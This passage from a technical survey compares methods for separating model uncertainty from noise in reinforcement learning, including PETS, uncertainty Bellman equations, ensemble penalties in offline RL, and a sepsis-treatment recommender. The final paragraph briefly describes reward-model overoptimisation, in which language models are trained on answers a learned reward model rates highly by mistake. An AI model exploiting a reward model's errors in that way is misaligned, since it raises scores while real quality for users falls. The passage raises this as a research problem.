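Gaussian processes become slow with large datasets and model abrupt changes poorly, such as a robot's foot hitting the ground. Chua, Calandra and colleagues (2018) instead used an ensemble of five neural networks in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models*. They trained each network on its own random resample of the data to predict a normal distribution over next states. They called the method PETS, for probabilistic ensembles with trajectory sampling.

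PETS plans at every step instead of using a separate policy. It simulates many candidate action sequences, finds one with a high average reward, takes only the first action, and plans again from the next state. For each candidate sequence it simulates 20 particles, which are imagined copies of the system that all start from the current state. One version picks a new network for every particle at every step. The other assigns each particle a network at the start and keeps it, on the grounds that the true dynamics do not change over time.

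Chua and colleagues note that only the version with fixed networks can separate noise from model uncertainty. With redrawn networks, each particle passes through a mixture of models, so the particles can't be grouped by model. Even with fixed networks, the split would be rough at these settings. Twenty particles shared evenly among five networks leave four per network, so the bias of nested sampling adds a quarter of the noise variance to the estimated model uncertainty.

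PETS learned all four simulated control tasks in fewer than 100 trials each. On the half-cheetah, a two-legged running robot, it needed about an eighth as much data as Soft Actor-Critic and 1/125 as much as Proximal Policy Optimization, both standard model-free methods. When Chua and colleagues varied the design, ensembles of probabilistic networks did best on every task except balancing a pole on a cart. Single probabilistic networks came next, followed by ensembles without a noise estimate, and then a single network without one. How they propagated uncertainty, including whether they redrew the network, made only a minor difference.

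This result is weak evidence about how to estimate the spread of a return. PETS ranks actions by average reward, and redrawing the model leaves the fixed machine's average at 50. It also replans after every step, so errors can build up only over a short planning horizon. Whether to redraw the model would matter much more for an agent that penalised the variance of the total cost.

In the same comparison, moment matching worked well on low-dimensional tasks but was unreliable on the half-cheetah. Yarin Gal, Rowan McAllister and Rasmussen found in 2016 that moment matching could improve learning when they replaced PILCO's Gaussian process with a Bayesian neural network. They suggested that it smooths the objective and discourages policies whose outcomes split into separate groups. If so, an inaccurate forecast of the spread of outcomes may still help policy optimisation.

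### The variance of a value

Many methods learn a value function, the expected return from each state under a policy, instead of simulating trajectories during planning. A value averages over the noise, so its variance under the posterior is the epistemic part of the return's variance. In 2007, Shie Mannor and co-authors studied this parametric variance, which is distinct from the internal variance that noise causes within one model.

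For problems with a modest number of states, a computer can calculate both parts without roll-outs. Valdettaro and Faisal (2024), in *Offline Bayesian Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification and Posterior Value Optimisation in Finite-State MDPs*, draw models from a Dirichlet posterior. For each model, they put the policy's transition probabilities into a matrix $T$ and solve two linear systems. The values are $(I - \gamma T)^{-1} r$, where $I$ is the identity matrix and $r$ lists the rewards. The variances of the return are $(I - \gamma^2 T)^{-1} q$, where $q$ lists the variance that the next step adds from each state. This second formula is Sobel's recursion in matrix form. The variance of the values across models is the parametric part, and the average of the return variances is the internal part.

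For endless play with a discount factor of 0.9, these formulas give the fixed machine a value of either 100 or 0, so its parametric variance is 2,500 and its internal variance is zero. The coin machine has a value of 50, a parametric variance of zero and an internal variance of $25/(1 - 0.81) \approx 132$.

The average within each model is exact, so the method avoids the bias of nested sampling, and its only sampling error comes from using a finite number of models. However, the computation per model grows with the cube of the number of states. Valdettaro and Faisal found that, with fewer than 1,000 states and a discount factor of 0.999, solving the equations was still more efficient than simulating the long trajectories that such a discount factor requires. They also applied the method to a model of sepsis treatment in intensive care, which has a finite set of patient states and a fixed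 record of past decisions.

### Uncertainty Bellman equations

Solving a separate set of equations for every model is impractical when the states are video-game images. A recursion for the variance itself would avoid this, since a neural network could learn its solution in the same way that it learns a value function. O'Donoghue, Osband and colleagues (2018), in *The Uncertainty Bellman Equation and Exploration*, proposed one. For a policy $\pi$ over a fixed number of steps $H$, it reads

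$$u^h(s,a) = \nu^h(s,a) + \sum_{s',a'} \pi(a' \mid s')\, \bar P(s' \mid s,a)\, u^{h+1}(s',a')$$

Here $\bar P$ is the transition probability averaged over the posterior, and $\nu^h(s,a)$ is the local uncertainty about the reward and the next state at step $h$. The equation adds the local uncertainty to the average uncertainty that lies ahead, as the ordinary Bellman equation adds the immediate reward to the average value that follows. O'Donoghue and colleagues proved that the solution is an upper bound on the posterior variance of the values, assuming that the agent never visits a state twice in one episode and that the average rewards lie within known limits.

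The bound can be very loose. The local uncertainty is

$$\nu = \operatorname{Var}(\hat r) + Q_{\max}^2 \sum_{s'} \frac{\operatorname{Var}(\hat P(s'))}{\bar P(s')}$$

where $\hat r$ and $\hat P$ are the unknown average reward and transition probabilities, and $Q_{\max}$ is the largest total reward that the limits allow. Take the turbine's overspeed probability after 10 trials, which has a posterior mean of 0.25 and a variance of 0.0144. Over ten steps with average rewards between $-1$ and 1, $Q_{\max}^2$ is 100, so the transition term comes to about 7.7. If the values of the two possible next states are known and differ by only 1, the true contribution is 0.0144, less than a five-hundredth of that.

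O'Donoghue and colleagues compared the equation with a common alternative that adds standard deviations instead of variances. In their example, one action gives a single uncertain reward with variance $\sigma^2$, while another starts a chain of $H$ states whose rewards each have variance $\sigma^2/H$. After $n$ tries of each action, both values have a posterior variance of $\sigma^2/n$, which the equation gives exactly. Adding standard deviations along the chain gives a standard deviation of $\sigma\sqrt{H/n}$, which is too large by a factor of $\sqrt H$. With ten states, an agent that used this overestimate took much longer to learn that the single reward was better.

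Their example depends on each state having its own unknown reward. On the fixed machine, all plays share one unknown, so adding standard deviations is correct. Each play has a standard deviation of 5, so ten plays have a standard deviation of 50 and a variance of 2,500. Adding variances gives 250. The upper bound therefore also requires that states not share an unknown, a condition the two stated assumptions leave implicit. O'Donoghue and colleagues suggest removing repeat visits by making a separate copy of each state for every time step. Ten copies of the fixed machine satisfy both assumptions, but they share one unknown, so the supposed upper bound of 250 is a tenth of the true variance.

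In the deep-learning version, a network learned an approximate solution, which the agent used to choose which actions to explore. A standard deep Q-network performed better on 51 of 57 Atari games when it explored this way than when it took occasional random actions. This comparison measures how useful the estimate is for exploration, not how close it is to the true variance. In 2019, Markou and Rasmussen found that the bound was loose, which made exploration less efficient in small problems.

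### An exact equation and its conditions

Luis, Bottero and colleagues (2023), in *Model-Based Uncertainty in Value Functions*, replaced the bound with an equality. Their theorem applies to problems with finitely many states and makes two assumptions. The transition probabilities at different states must be independent under the posterior, and the agent must never return to a state within an episode. For any policy, the posterior variance $U(s)$ of the value then satisfies

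$$U(s) = \gamma^2 u(s) + \gamma^2 \sum_{a,s'} \pi(a \mid s)\, \bar p(s' \mid s,a)\, U(s')$$

$$u(s) = \operatorname{Var}_{\bar p}\left[\bar V(s')\right] - \mathbb{E}_p\left[\operatorname{Var}_{p}\left[V^{p}(s')\right]\right]$$

In these equations, $\bar p$ is the averaged transition function, $\bar V$ is the average value, and $V^p$ is the value under one model $p$. The inner variances are over the next action and state. The term $\operatorname{Var}_{\bar p}[\bar V(s')]$ is the total uncertainty about how good the next state will be, measured using $\bar V$. Subtracting the average noise within the individual models leaves a local measure of model uncertainty.

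A two-stage gamble reproduces the numbers in the paper's toy example. A player reaches a prize room with an unknown probability, either 0.7 or 0.6, and otherwise gets nothing. The room's worth is also unknown, either 50 or 40. The two unknowns are independent, and both options for each are equally likely. The expected value at the start is the product of the two unknowns, so it is 35, 30, 28 or 24, with a variance of 15.7.

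The room's own variance is 25. The recursion multiplies this by the average probability of reaching the room, which gives $0.65 \cdot 25 = 16.25$, more than the true total of 15.7. Because the probability of reaching the room multiplies its value, the variance should be multiplied by the square of that probability, which averages only 0.425. The local term corrects for this. By the formula, it is $460.69 - 461.25 = -0.56$, which brings the total down to 15.7.

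The local uncertainty $u$ can be negative because it is not itself a variance. Zhou and co-authors published an earlier equation in 2020 that uses only the variance due to the unknown probability of reaching the room, which is $45^2 \cdot 0.0025 = 5.06$. The total then becomes 21.3, an overestimate of 36 per cent. Luis and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the earlier equation never underestimates the variance. The overestimate disappears when the values of the next states are known, or when both the environment and the policy are deterministic.

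The independence assumption excludes much of what makes model error persist. Luis and colleagues describe the ban on repeat visits as harmless, because adding a time step to the state removes any cycle. But the copies of a state at different times then share the same unknown probabilities, so they aren't independent. Treating them as independent makes the equation valid for a different belief, in which somebody resets the fixed machine before every play. The equation again gives 250. Neural network models also break the assumption, because changing their weights alters the predictions for many states at once.

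In practice, violations of the theorem's assumptions can produce negative variances, so Luis and colleagues usually set negative local terms to zero. The resulting variance is no longer exact even where the theorem applies, but it still lies between the true variance and Zhou's bound.

Luis and colleagues tested whether the estimates help an agent explore. Each agent chose the policy with the highest average value plus a multiple of the estimated standard deviation. One agent estimated the standard deviation with the new equation, one with Zhou's bound, and one with the plain variance of the values across sampled models. In a grid like the one in Zanger's treasure-diving example, the new equation gave the fastest learning and the lowest regret, meaning the reward lost relative to the best policy. It also had the lowest regret in a building with seven rooms, where the agent can revisit states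 and its moves sometimes fail. In a pendulum task with three levels of noise, it did better than Zhou's bound at every level. The gains were smaller on three simulated walking robots, where an agent with no exploration bonus was a strong competitor. Luis and colleagues say that these continuous-control results do not support broad claims.

The seven-room result is not evidence that the equation's variance is more accurate. The plain variance across sampled models needs neither assumption, and the problem is small enough for the agent to compute each model's values exactly. Luis and colleagues attribute the plain variance's higher regret to its larger estimates. But in a building where the agent returns to the same cells, the true variance should be larger than the equation allows, for the same reason that 2,500 is larger than 250. The agent with the smaller estimate may have explored by a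 more suitable amount. The equation does have the practical advantage that it was less sensitive to the number of sampled models.

For the continuous tasks, Luis and colleagues trained a separate value network for each member of an ensemble. The algorithm they built on picks a random member at every step of a roll-out. They added roll-outs that use the same member throughout, so that each value network would learn values under a single model.

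### Ensembles of return distributions

A value function gives only the average return. Distributional reinforcement learning estimates the whole distribution of returns, often by a list of quantiles, which are the levels that the return stays below with given probabilities. The spread of the quantiles is meant to represent noise. Where data are scarce, however, the quantiles themselves are uncertain. Clements, Van Delft and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Risk and Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, therefore treat the network's weights $\theta$ as uncertain and compare the quantiles that different weights produce. With $y_i(\theta)$ for quantile $i$, they define

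$$\text{epistemic} = \mathbb{E}_i\left[\operatorname{Var}_\theta(y_i)\right], \qquad \text{aleatoric} = \operatorname{Var}_i\left(\mathbb{E}_\theta[y_i]\right)$$

The epistemic part is the variance of each quantile across the networks, averaged over the quantiles. The aleatoric part is the variance among the quantiles after each one has been averaged across the networks. The two parts add up to the total variance, but they differ from the usual epistemic and aleatoric parts.

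Suppose one network predicts quantiles of 5 and 5 and another predicts 0 and 10. Under the usual split, the epistemic variance is 0 because both networks have a mean of 5, and the aleatoric variance is 12.5, the average of their variances of 0 and 25. Under the quantile definitions, the epistemic variance is 6.25 because the networks differ by 5 on each quantile. The aleatoric variance is also 6.25, which is the variance of the averaged quantiles, 2.5 and 7.5.

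The networks in this example predict the same average return but different amounts of noise. The usual split counts that difference as noise, while the quantile split counts it as model uncertainty. The two splits give the same result if the networks' lists of quantiles differ only by a constant shift, as they do for both gambling machines. The quantile split is useful when the shape of the distribution matters, since more data would settle whether the return is always 5 or varies between 0 and 10. The usual split is better for measuring how far an agent's expected return could be wrong, and here it correctly gives a model uncertainty of 0.

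Clements and colleagues prove that the variance of a single network's quantiles overestimates the noise on average, but this holds only under their definition of noise. In the usual split of total variance into aleatoric and epistemic parts, the average of the quantile variance over networks is exactly the aleatoric part.

To save computation, Clements and colleagues estimate both parts from two networks, $A$ and $B$. Half the average squared difference between matching quantiles estimates the epistemic part, and the covariance between the two lists of quantiles estimates the aleatoric part. For the networks in the example, these estimates are 12.5 and 0, rather than 6.25 each. The estimates are right only on average over many pairs, including pairs in which both draws produce the same prediction. Clements and colleagues show that the error shrinks as the number of quantiles grows, provided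 that the network's outputs are uncorrelated. On the fixed machine the outputs are perfectly correlated, because every quantile is 10 under one setting and 0 under the other. Two draws therefore give an epistemic estimate of 0 or 50 with equal probability, however many quantiles there are, although the true value is 25. In their tests on a toy problem, narrow networks had strongly correlated outputs and poor uncertainty estimates, while wider ones did better.

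Their agent uses its estimates of noise and model uncertainty separately. It lowers each action's value in proportion to the estimated noise, adds a random amount whose spread depends on the model uncertainty, and takes the action with the highest result. In a small grid world, a route along a windy cliff edge returned 4.8 on average, while a safe route always returned 4. Over 30 training runs, the agent with both estimates fell off the cliff least often. A version that measured noise by the ordinary variance of the quantiles took longer to settle on the safe route.

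The larger test used MinAtar, a set of five simplified Atari games, with ten runs of 5 million steps for each method. Clements and colleagues report that their agent significantly outperformed a standard deep Q-network, the quantile-based version it was built on, and a method that explores with an ensemble. Even at the end of training, 10 to 20 per cent of the agent's actions were exploratory. The researchers tuned the exploration settings for all the methods on one of the five games. The agent ignored noise in this test, so the scores reflect only the use of the epistemic estimate. No competitor used the same networks with the usual split between epistemic uncertainty and noise, so it is unclear whether the new definition contributed to the gain.

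These estimates also do not cover a whole trajectory, unlike the total cost of ten plays. The networks learn from targets that combine the next reward with a network's own prediction of the later return. Clements and colleagues acknowledge that the epistemic estimate therefore measures uncertainty about this one-step target, though it can still identify rarely visited actions. *Stochastic Actor-Critic* (Özalp, 2026) deliberately limits the noise estimate to one step by replacing the later return with its mean. For ten plays of the coin machine, this gives a variance of 25 instead of 250. Özalp uses the one-step estimate to counter inflated value estimates, which he attributes to variability in the training targets. An operator who wants to know how much the total cost could vary needs the larger figure.

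## Penalising model risk and noise risk when the data are fixed

If an agent can estimate how much of a policy's cost comes from noise and how much from model uncertainty, it can use both estimates when it searches for a policy. These estimates matter most when the data are fixed, because the agent then cannot discover its mistakes by trial.

### Why offline search exploits model errors

Suppose that 100 candidate policies would each have a cost of 50 on the real turbine, and that a fitted model predicts each cost with an independent, normally distributed error whose mean is zero and whose standard deviation is 5. The lowest of the 100 predictions will be about 37.5 on average. A search that picks the policy with the lowest prediction will therefore underestimate its cost by about 12.5 on average, because it selects the policy with the largest error in that direction, even though the model's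 errors average zero across all policies. Gradient descent considers far more than 100 policies, and the model's errors are larger where the logs have no data.

An agent with access to the turbine would run the chosen policy, observe a cost of 50 and add the new measurements to its data. The model would then improve in the region where its errors had misled the search. An offline agent can't collect new measurements, so it has to judge beforehand which predictions to distrust.

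### Separate weights for the two risks

Depeweg and colleagues add a penalty to the expected cost of a policy. If $c_t$ is the cost at step $t$, $C$ the total over $T$ steps and $W$ the weights of the dynamics network, the policy search minimises

$$J = \mathbb{E}[C] + \sum_{t=1}^{T} \sqrt{\beta^2 \operatorname{Var}_W\left(\mathbb{E}[c_t \mid W]\right) + \gamma^2\, \mathbb{E}_W\left[\operatorname{Var}(c_t \mid W)\right]}$$

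The first variance is the epistemic risk at step $t$ and the second is the aleatoric risk. The designer chooses the weights $\beta$ and $\gamma$ (this $\gamma$ is not the discount factor). Setting both to zero gives ordinary policy search, and setting them equal gives the traditional penalty on the total standard deviation, applied at each step.

To estimate the criterion, the program draws $M$ sets of network weights from the posterior and simulates $N$ roll-outs with each, all from the same starting state. For each step, it puts the $MN$ costs in a table with one row per set of weights. The average of the whole table estimates the expected cost, the variance of the row averages estimates the epistemic risk, and the average variance within the rows estimates the aleatoric risk. On the industrial simulator, the tables for 100 steps hold 125,000 simulated costs for each starting state. Gradient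 descent then adjusts the policy to lower $J$.

For one play of the coin machine, the epistemic risk is 0 and the aleatoric risk is 25, so $J = 5 + 5\gamma$. For the fixed machine, $J = 5 + 5\beta$. An agent with $\beta = 4$ and $\gamma = 0$ scores the coin machine at 5 and the fixed machine at 25, although no play can cost more than 10. It would rather pay 9 for certain than play the fixed machine once. Large weights can make the agent more cautious than worst-case planning would.

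The bias of nested sampling makes the program penalise noise even when $\gamma = 0$, with an effective weight of $\beta/\sqrt{N}$. At $\beta = 4$ and $N = 25$, that weight is 0.8, and the coin machine scores about 9 instead of 5.

Depeweg and colleagues penalise the risk in each step's cost instead of the total cost because low risk at every step guarantees low risk for the total, but not the reverse. For example, suppose a machine charges 10 on one of two plays and 0 on the other, in random order. The total is always 10, but the charge for each play has a standard deviation of 5.

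The stricter version penalises noise more heavily than model error, relative to their effects on the total cost. Over ten plays, the standard deviations of the individual plays add up to 50 for both machines. The standard deviation of the total is also 50 for the fixed machine, but only 15.8 for the coin machine. Over 100 independent steps with equal standard deviations, the sum of those standard deviations is ten times the standard deviation of the total. For a given value of $\gamma$, the penalty on noise relative to its effect on the total cost therefore grows with the horizon.

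### Epistemic risk as expected model bias

The case for penalising epistemic risk rests on a link to model bias. Depeweg and colleagues define the bias of a policy as

$$b = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left(\mathbb{E}_{\text{true}}[c_t] - \mathbb{E}[c_t]\right)^2$$

where the first expectation is over runs on the real system and the second is the forecast averaged over models. Nobody can compute $b$ without the real system. So they assume that the real system is itself a network of the kind they fit, with weights $W_{\text{true}}$, and that these weights are a random draw from the approximate posterior. The true expected cost at step $t$ is then $\mathbb{E}[c_t \mid W_{\text{true}}]$, a random quantity whose mean is the forecast. The average squared distance of a random quantity from its mean is its variance, and so

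$$\mathbb{E}[b] = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \operatorname{Var}_W\left(\mathbb{E}[c_t \mid W]\right)$$

The right-hand side is the epistemic risk summed over the steps. On the fixed machine, the forecast is 5 and the true average is either 10 or 0, so the squared bias is 25 in both cases, which equals the epistemic variance. The coin machine has neither bias nor epistemic risk.

The criterion penalises the square roots of these variances, for which the equality becomes an inequality. Depeweg and colleagues (2017) measured bias by absolute differences and showed that its expected value is at most the sum of the epistemic standard deviations. For example, if an agent gives probability 0.1 to "always 10" and 0.9 to "always 0", the expected absolute bias is 1.8 and the standard deviation is 3.

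The argument depends mostly on the premise that the truth is a draw from the approximate posterior. Suppose the approximation puts probability 0.99 on "always 0" and 0.01 on "always 10". The epistemic variance is 0.99, but if the machine in fact always charges 10, the squared bias is 98. The variance matches the average squared bias only if beliefs this confident are wrong about once in a hundred cases. If they are wrong once in ten, the average squared bias is 9.8, or ten times the epistemic risk. A posterior that is too narrow therefore understates the bias. With variational Bayes, the epistemic part of the split vanished in Depeweg and colleagues' toy problems, so a penalty on epistemic risk alone would have almost no effect.

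Policy search makes a faulty approximation more harmful. With the exact posterior and a prior that matches how such systems vary, the equality holds for any policy the search selects, because the posterior already reflects everything in the data. In the example of the 100 policies, a prior under which their costs were similar would have moved the prediction of 37.5, which was low by chance, back towards 50. With an approximate posterior, the search tends to find policies for which the approximation understates both the cost and the epistemic risk, so the premise is least reliable for the policies the search is most likely to return.

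Low bias also does not imply good performance. A policy that performs predictably badly has no bias, and the squared difference counts results that are better than expected as heavily as results that are worse.

### Two simulators, two best settings

Depeweg and colleagues tested the criterion on two simulators, which let them compare each policy's predicted cost with its real cost.

The first was the industrial benchmark, a public simulator inspired by real industrial plants. The controller that produced the data steered two settings, velocity and gain, back towards the range from 40 to 60 whenever they left it, although both can take any value from 0 to 100. The 30,000 recorded transitions therefore left much of the state space unexplored. The policy trained without any penalty had high bias and high real cost. From one plotted starting state, its predicted and real costs diverged after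 about 20 of the 100 steps. With only the epistemic penalty ($\beta = 4$, $\gamma = 0$), the two stayed close, and the real cost was lower. With $\beta = 0$ and $\gamma = 4$, the costs varied less from run to run, but the bias was slightly higher than under the epistemic penalty.

Across the whole test, raising $\beta$ reduced the bias but increased the average cost. The trade-off between the two was best at $\gamma = 0$, and any weight on noise made it worse. This is unsurprising, since a penalty on noise makes the policy give up some performance on these measures to reduce variability between runs, which neither measure counts.

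The second simulator was a modified version of HAWC2, which engineers use to study wind turbines. The data were only about 5,000 transitions, logged from a controller that stayed close to a neutral action. The best trade-offs came from a heavy weight on noise ($\gamma = 7.5$), even though the test measured the same two quantities as before. Depeweg and colleagues explain that the noisy regions of the turbine's state space are those where turbulence strongly affects the average cost, so avoiding noise was an indirect way to avoid high costs.

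Alternatively, with so few data and so much turbulence, the network may have modelled some of its own errors as noise, so that a penalty on noise would also have penalised part of the model uncertainty. The experiment can't distinguish the two explanations. In either case, the best value of $\gamma$ doesn't depend only on the operator's attitude to variable costs, because a noise penalty can help even an operator who cares only about the average cost.

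The researchers found that 0 suited one system and 7.5 the other by running the finished policies on the true simulators. An operator who has only logs can't do this, and using the model to decide how strongly to penalise its own errors is unreliable.

A simpler baseline used a network without noise and penalised risk, measured as the average Euclidean distance from each simulated state to the nearest of a set of points that summarised the training data. On the industrial benchmark, this also reduced bias while raising cost, but the trade-off was worse than with the Bayesian network. Distance doesn't reflect that some parts of a system are harder to learn than others, and it changes with the units of each measurement. Since the baseline also used a different dynamics model, the comparison doesn't show how much of the gap came from the measure of risk.

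### Penalties on ensembles of dynamics models

In 2020, two methods brought uncertainty penalties to ensembles of ordinary neural networks. MOPO, by Tianhe Yu and colleagues, subtracts a penalty from the reward of every simulated step:

$$\tilde r(s,a) = r(s,a) - \lambda\, u(s,a)$$

If $u$ is at least as large as the model's error at each state and action, and $\lambda$ is large enough, a policy's penalised return is a lower bound on its real return. Nobody can observe the model's error, so in practice MOPO sets $u$ to the largest standard deviation that any member of the ensemble predicts.

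MOReL, by Rahul Kidambi and colleagues, stops the simulation and gives the agent a large negative reward if any two ensemble members' predictions differ by more than a threshold. The policy learns to stay where the predictions agree.

Both methods aim at model uncertainty, but they treat the gambling machines in opposite ways when applied to predicted costs. On the coin machine, every member predicts a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 5, so MOPO imposes a penalty and MOReL doesn't. On the fixed machine, every member predicts a standard deviation of zero, so MOPO imposes no penalty, but the members' predictions differ by 10, so MOReL stops the simulation. MOPO's practical measure is therefore an estimate of noise. It could still work on the deterministic robot simulators that researchers used as benchmarks, because any noise a network predicts in a noiseless system is a sign of poor fit.

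*Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Ball and colleagues, 2022) compared MOPO's and MOReL's penalties with several others, including the standard deviation of the pooled forecast, which combines model uncertainty and noise. The choice of penalty interacted with the number of models, the length of the roll-outs and the weight $\lambda$. Tuning these together greatly improved performance, and the best settings were far from those that earlier researchers had chosen by hand. A difference in performance between two published methods may therefore reflect tuning as much as the measure of uncertainty.

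### One penalty for both risks

Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2022), in *One Risk to Rule Them All*, argued that an offline agent should avoid bad outcomes whether they come from the model or from the environment, so it need not separate the two risks. Their method, 1R2R, draws several possible next states from an ensemble at every simulated step and makes those with low estimated value more likely. With CVaR at a level of 0.1, it picks the next state from the worst tenth of those drawn. A standard learning algorithm then trains the policy on a mixture of these pessimistic transitions and real data.

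Rigter and colleagues show that if predictions are normally distributed and the value function is locally linear with slope $K$, the value of the next state has variance $K^2(\sigma_E^2 + \sigma_A^2)$, where $\sigma_E$ is the standard deviation due to disagreement between models and $\sigma_A$ the one due to noise. CVaR at 0.1 then equals the expected value minus 1.75 standard deviations. In this special case, 1R2R applies the same kind of penalty at each step as Depeweg and colleagues' criterion with $\beta = \gamma = 1.75$.

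In a one-step example, a standard agent chooses an action of 1, which lies outside the data and has a high predicted value only because the model extrapolates badly. Among the recorded actions, 0.4 has the highest average reward, but its outcome is noisy. The risk-averse agent chooses $-0.35$, which is well covered by data and fairly predictable. An agent averse only to model uncertainty would presumably have chosen 0.4.

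The researchers tested 1R2R on D4RL, a standard collection of recorded data from simulated deterministic robots, with scores scaled from roughly 0 to 100. On one mixed dataset for a hopping robot, two versions of 1R2R scored about 93, while the same algorithm without risk aversion scored 55. On several other datasets, training without risk aversion diverged, and replacing the ensemble with a single model also made training unstable in some cases. Risk aversion did not always help. On mixed data for a two-legged walker, the version without it scored 92.7, while one version of 1R2R scored 88.4.

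In two further tasks with random transitions, the researchers judged each method mainly by its average return over the worst tenth of runs. In one task the agent converts money at a fluctuating exchange rate before a deadline, and in the other it chooses doses of two HIV drugs whose effectiveness varies. RAMBO, an earlier method by the same group, guards against model error but does not penalise noise risk. CODAC is a risk-averse method that learns a distribution of returns without a dynamics model.

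| Method | Currency, worst tenth | Currency, average | HIV, worst tenth | HIV, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1R2R (CVaR) | 64.0 | 78.8 | 53.9 | 73.5 |
| 1R2R without risk aversion | 31.4 | 99.7 | 41.2 | 56.7 |
| 1R2R with a single model | 61.3 | 80.1 | 47.3 | 64.3 |
| RAMBO | 28.7 | 99.6 | 52.5 | 73.3 |
| CODAC | 67.6 | 74.0 | 26.7 | 59.9 |
| MOPO | 55.0 | 64.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

In the currency task, noise was the main risk. Using a single model instead of an ensemble made little difference, and RAMBO did poorly in bad runs despite a high average. In the HIV task, RAMBO almost matched 1R2R, so protection against model error seems to have been enough. MOPO's currency scores resemble those of a noise-averse agent, as its practical penalty would suggest: its average was low, but it did fairly well in bad runs. However, its results varied widely between training runs, with a standard deviation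 of about 22.

As in the two industrial simulators, the part of the uncertainty that mattered depended on the system and on how the researchers scored it. With a joint penalty, the designer does not have to decide which part matters, but also cannot penalise one risk and ignore the other. Rigter and colleagues did not compare the joint penalty with separately weighted ones. Like Depeweg and colleagues, they needed the true environment for tuning. They ran policies online to choose the roll-out length and the strength of the risk aversion.

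1R2R performed poorly when the data came from two quite different controllers. With such data for the walker under strong random pushes, it scored 10.8 in the worst tenth of runs, while TD3+BC, which has no dynamics model and keeps the policy close to the recorded actions, scored 60.2.

### Showing both uncertainties to a clinician

In medicine, an agent can report its uncertainty to a person instead of building it into the policy. *Enabling risk-aware Reinforcement Learning for medical interventions through uncertainty decomposition* (Festor, Luise and colleagues, 2021) used intensive-care records to train an agent that recommends doses of intravenous fluid and of drugs that raise blood pressure for patients with sepsis. The simplified model had 752 patient states and 25 possible treatments, with a decision every four hours. For each of the 18,800 combinations of state and treatment, the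 agent estimated both model uncertainty and noise with the quantile split of Clements and colleagues.

The researchers first checked the estimates on small grids. When they removed almost all data about moves from the central cell of one grid, the epistemic estimate rose for that cell. When they added a wind that pushed the agent off a cliff 20 per cent of the time, the aleatoric estimate was highest where the wind could do most damage. On the hospital data, high epistemic uncertainty appeared only in the less visited states.

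A clinician would see a confidence score based on the epistemic estimate and a range of outcomes based on the aleatoric one. High noise with low model uncertainty is a reason to watch the patient closely, while high model uncertainty is a reason to give the recommendation little weight. With a single combined figure, the clinician could not tell which response is appropriate. *Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Uncertainty Aware Control* (2021) pursued a similar aim with a learned distribution of returns and an ensemble trained on resampled data.

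Festor and colleagues present their work as a proof of concept. They did not test whether clinicians decide better with the two figures, or whether recommendations with low estimated uncertainty were more often right. The second question matters especially because they suggest that staff could concentrate on patients with high uncertainty and leave the rest to the system. Wrong recommendations with low estimated uncertainty would then receive the least supervision.

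### Recent work on uncertain values

Two methods from 2025 and 2026 apply the penalty to learned values instead of to a dynamics model. Both use several critics, networks that each estimate the expected return of an action.

Neggatu, Houssineau and Montana (2025), in *Evaluation-Time Policy Switching for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, train two policies on the same data. One maximises the estimated return, and the other imitates the recorded actions. Only when the agent acts does it choose between them. It takes the first policy's action if

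$$Q_{\text{med}}(s, a_{\text{RL}}) - f\, \sigma_Q(s, a_{\text{RL}}) \ge Q_{\text{med}}(s, a_{\text{BC}})$$

and otherwise imitates. Here $Q_{\text{med}}$ is the median estimate of ten critics, $\sigma_Q$ is their standard deviation, and $a_{\text{RL}}$ and $a_{\text{BC}}$ are the two proposed actions. The weight $f$ is larger when the returns in the dataset vary less.

Neggatu and colleagues call that variation aleatoric uncertainty, but they use it to measure how diverse the recorded behaviour is, and the agent becomes less cautious as it increases. Returns in the coin machine's logs would vary widely, so they would reduce the agent's caution, although the variation is pure noise and gives no information about other actions.

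In a medium-sized maze where a simulated four-legged robot earns a reward only at the goal, imitation alone scored 0 and the return-maximising policy 8.3, while switching between them scored 63.3. On recordings of an expert walker, switching scored 105.4, close to the 108.2 of imitation and far above the 26.7 of the return-maximising policy. But on recordings of an expert hopper, switching scored only 37.8, against 110.6 for imitation. Neggatu and colleagues found that the narrow data had made the critics overconfident, so their disagreement did not reliably identify unfamiliar actions. The method used the same settings for all the locomotion datasets, which partly addresses the tuning problem.

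*Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Chenreddy and Delage, 2026) starts from SAC-N, a method that values each action by the lowest estimate among its critics. This can be too pessimistic because it assumes the worst for every action at once. Suppose an agent must choose between two machines with fixed costs. One is free and the other costs 10, but the agent doesn't know which is which. Choosing by coin toss costs 5 on average whichever machine is free, but taking the worst estimate for each machine separately puts the average at 10.

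Their method, ERSAC, keeps track of how the critics' estimates for different actions vary together. In its main version it draws an ellipsoid around the estimates, usually large enough to contain 90 per cent of them, and values a policy by the worst point inside. If $\mu$ lists the average estimate for each action, $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix and $\pi$ lists the policy's action probabilities, that worst value is

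$$\pi^\top \mu - \Upsilon \sqrt{\pi^\top \Sigma\, \pi}$$

where $\Upsilon$ is the radius of the ellipsoid. This is the expected return minus a multiple of its epistemic standard deviation, the same form as Depeweg and colleagues' penalty with $\gamma = 0$. For the pair of machines, the uncertainty cancels under the coin toss and the formula gives a cost of 5.

The gains were largest with little data, when model uncertainty should matter most. In a simulated moon landing with 1,000 recorded steps, SAC-N scored 69 and the ellipsoid version scored 97. With 100,000 steps, the scores were 98 and 104. In a small swimming task, the scores were 47 and 60 on the smallest dataset and 99 and 100 on the largest. A version that replaces the ensemble with a single network also scored 97 on the smallest moon-landing dataset, with much less computation.

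Chenreddy and Delage also varied the risk attitude of the policy that generated the data. A cautious operator who always replaces machines early leaves no record of how old machines behave, however long the logs are. They acknowledge that, without extra regularisation during training, the critics can all converge on the same estimate, so the measured model uncertainty disappears even if that estimate is wrong.

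### The same penalty on a learned reward

Developers of language models face a similar problem when they learn a reward from a fixed dataset of human comparisons. People compare pairs of answers, and a network called a reward model learns to predict which answer they prefer. The developers then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model rates highly, including those it rates highly by mistake. Researchers call the result overoptimisation, in which the predicted reward keeps rising after the real quality has begun to fall.

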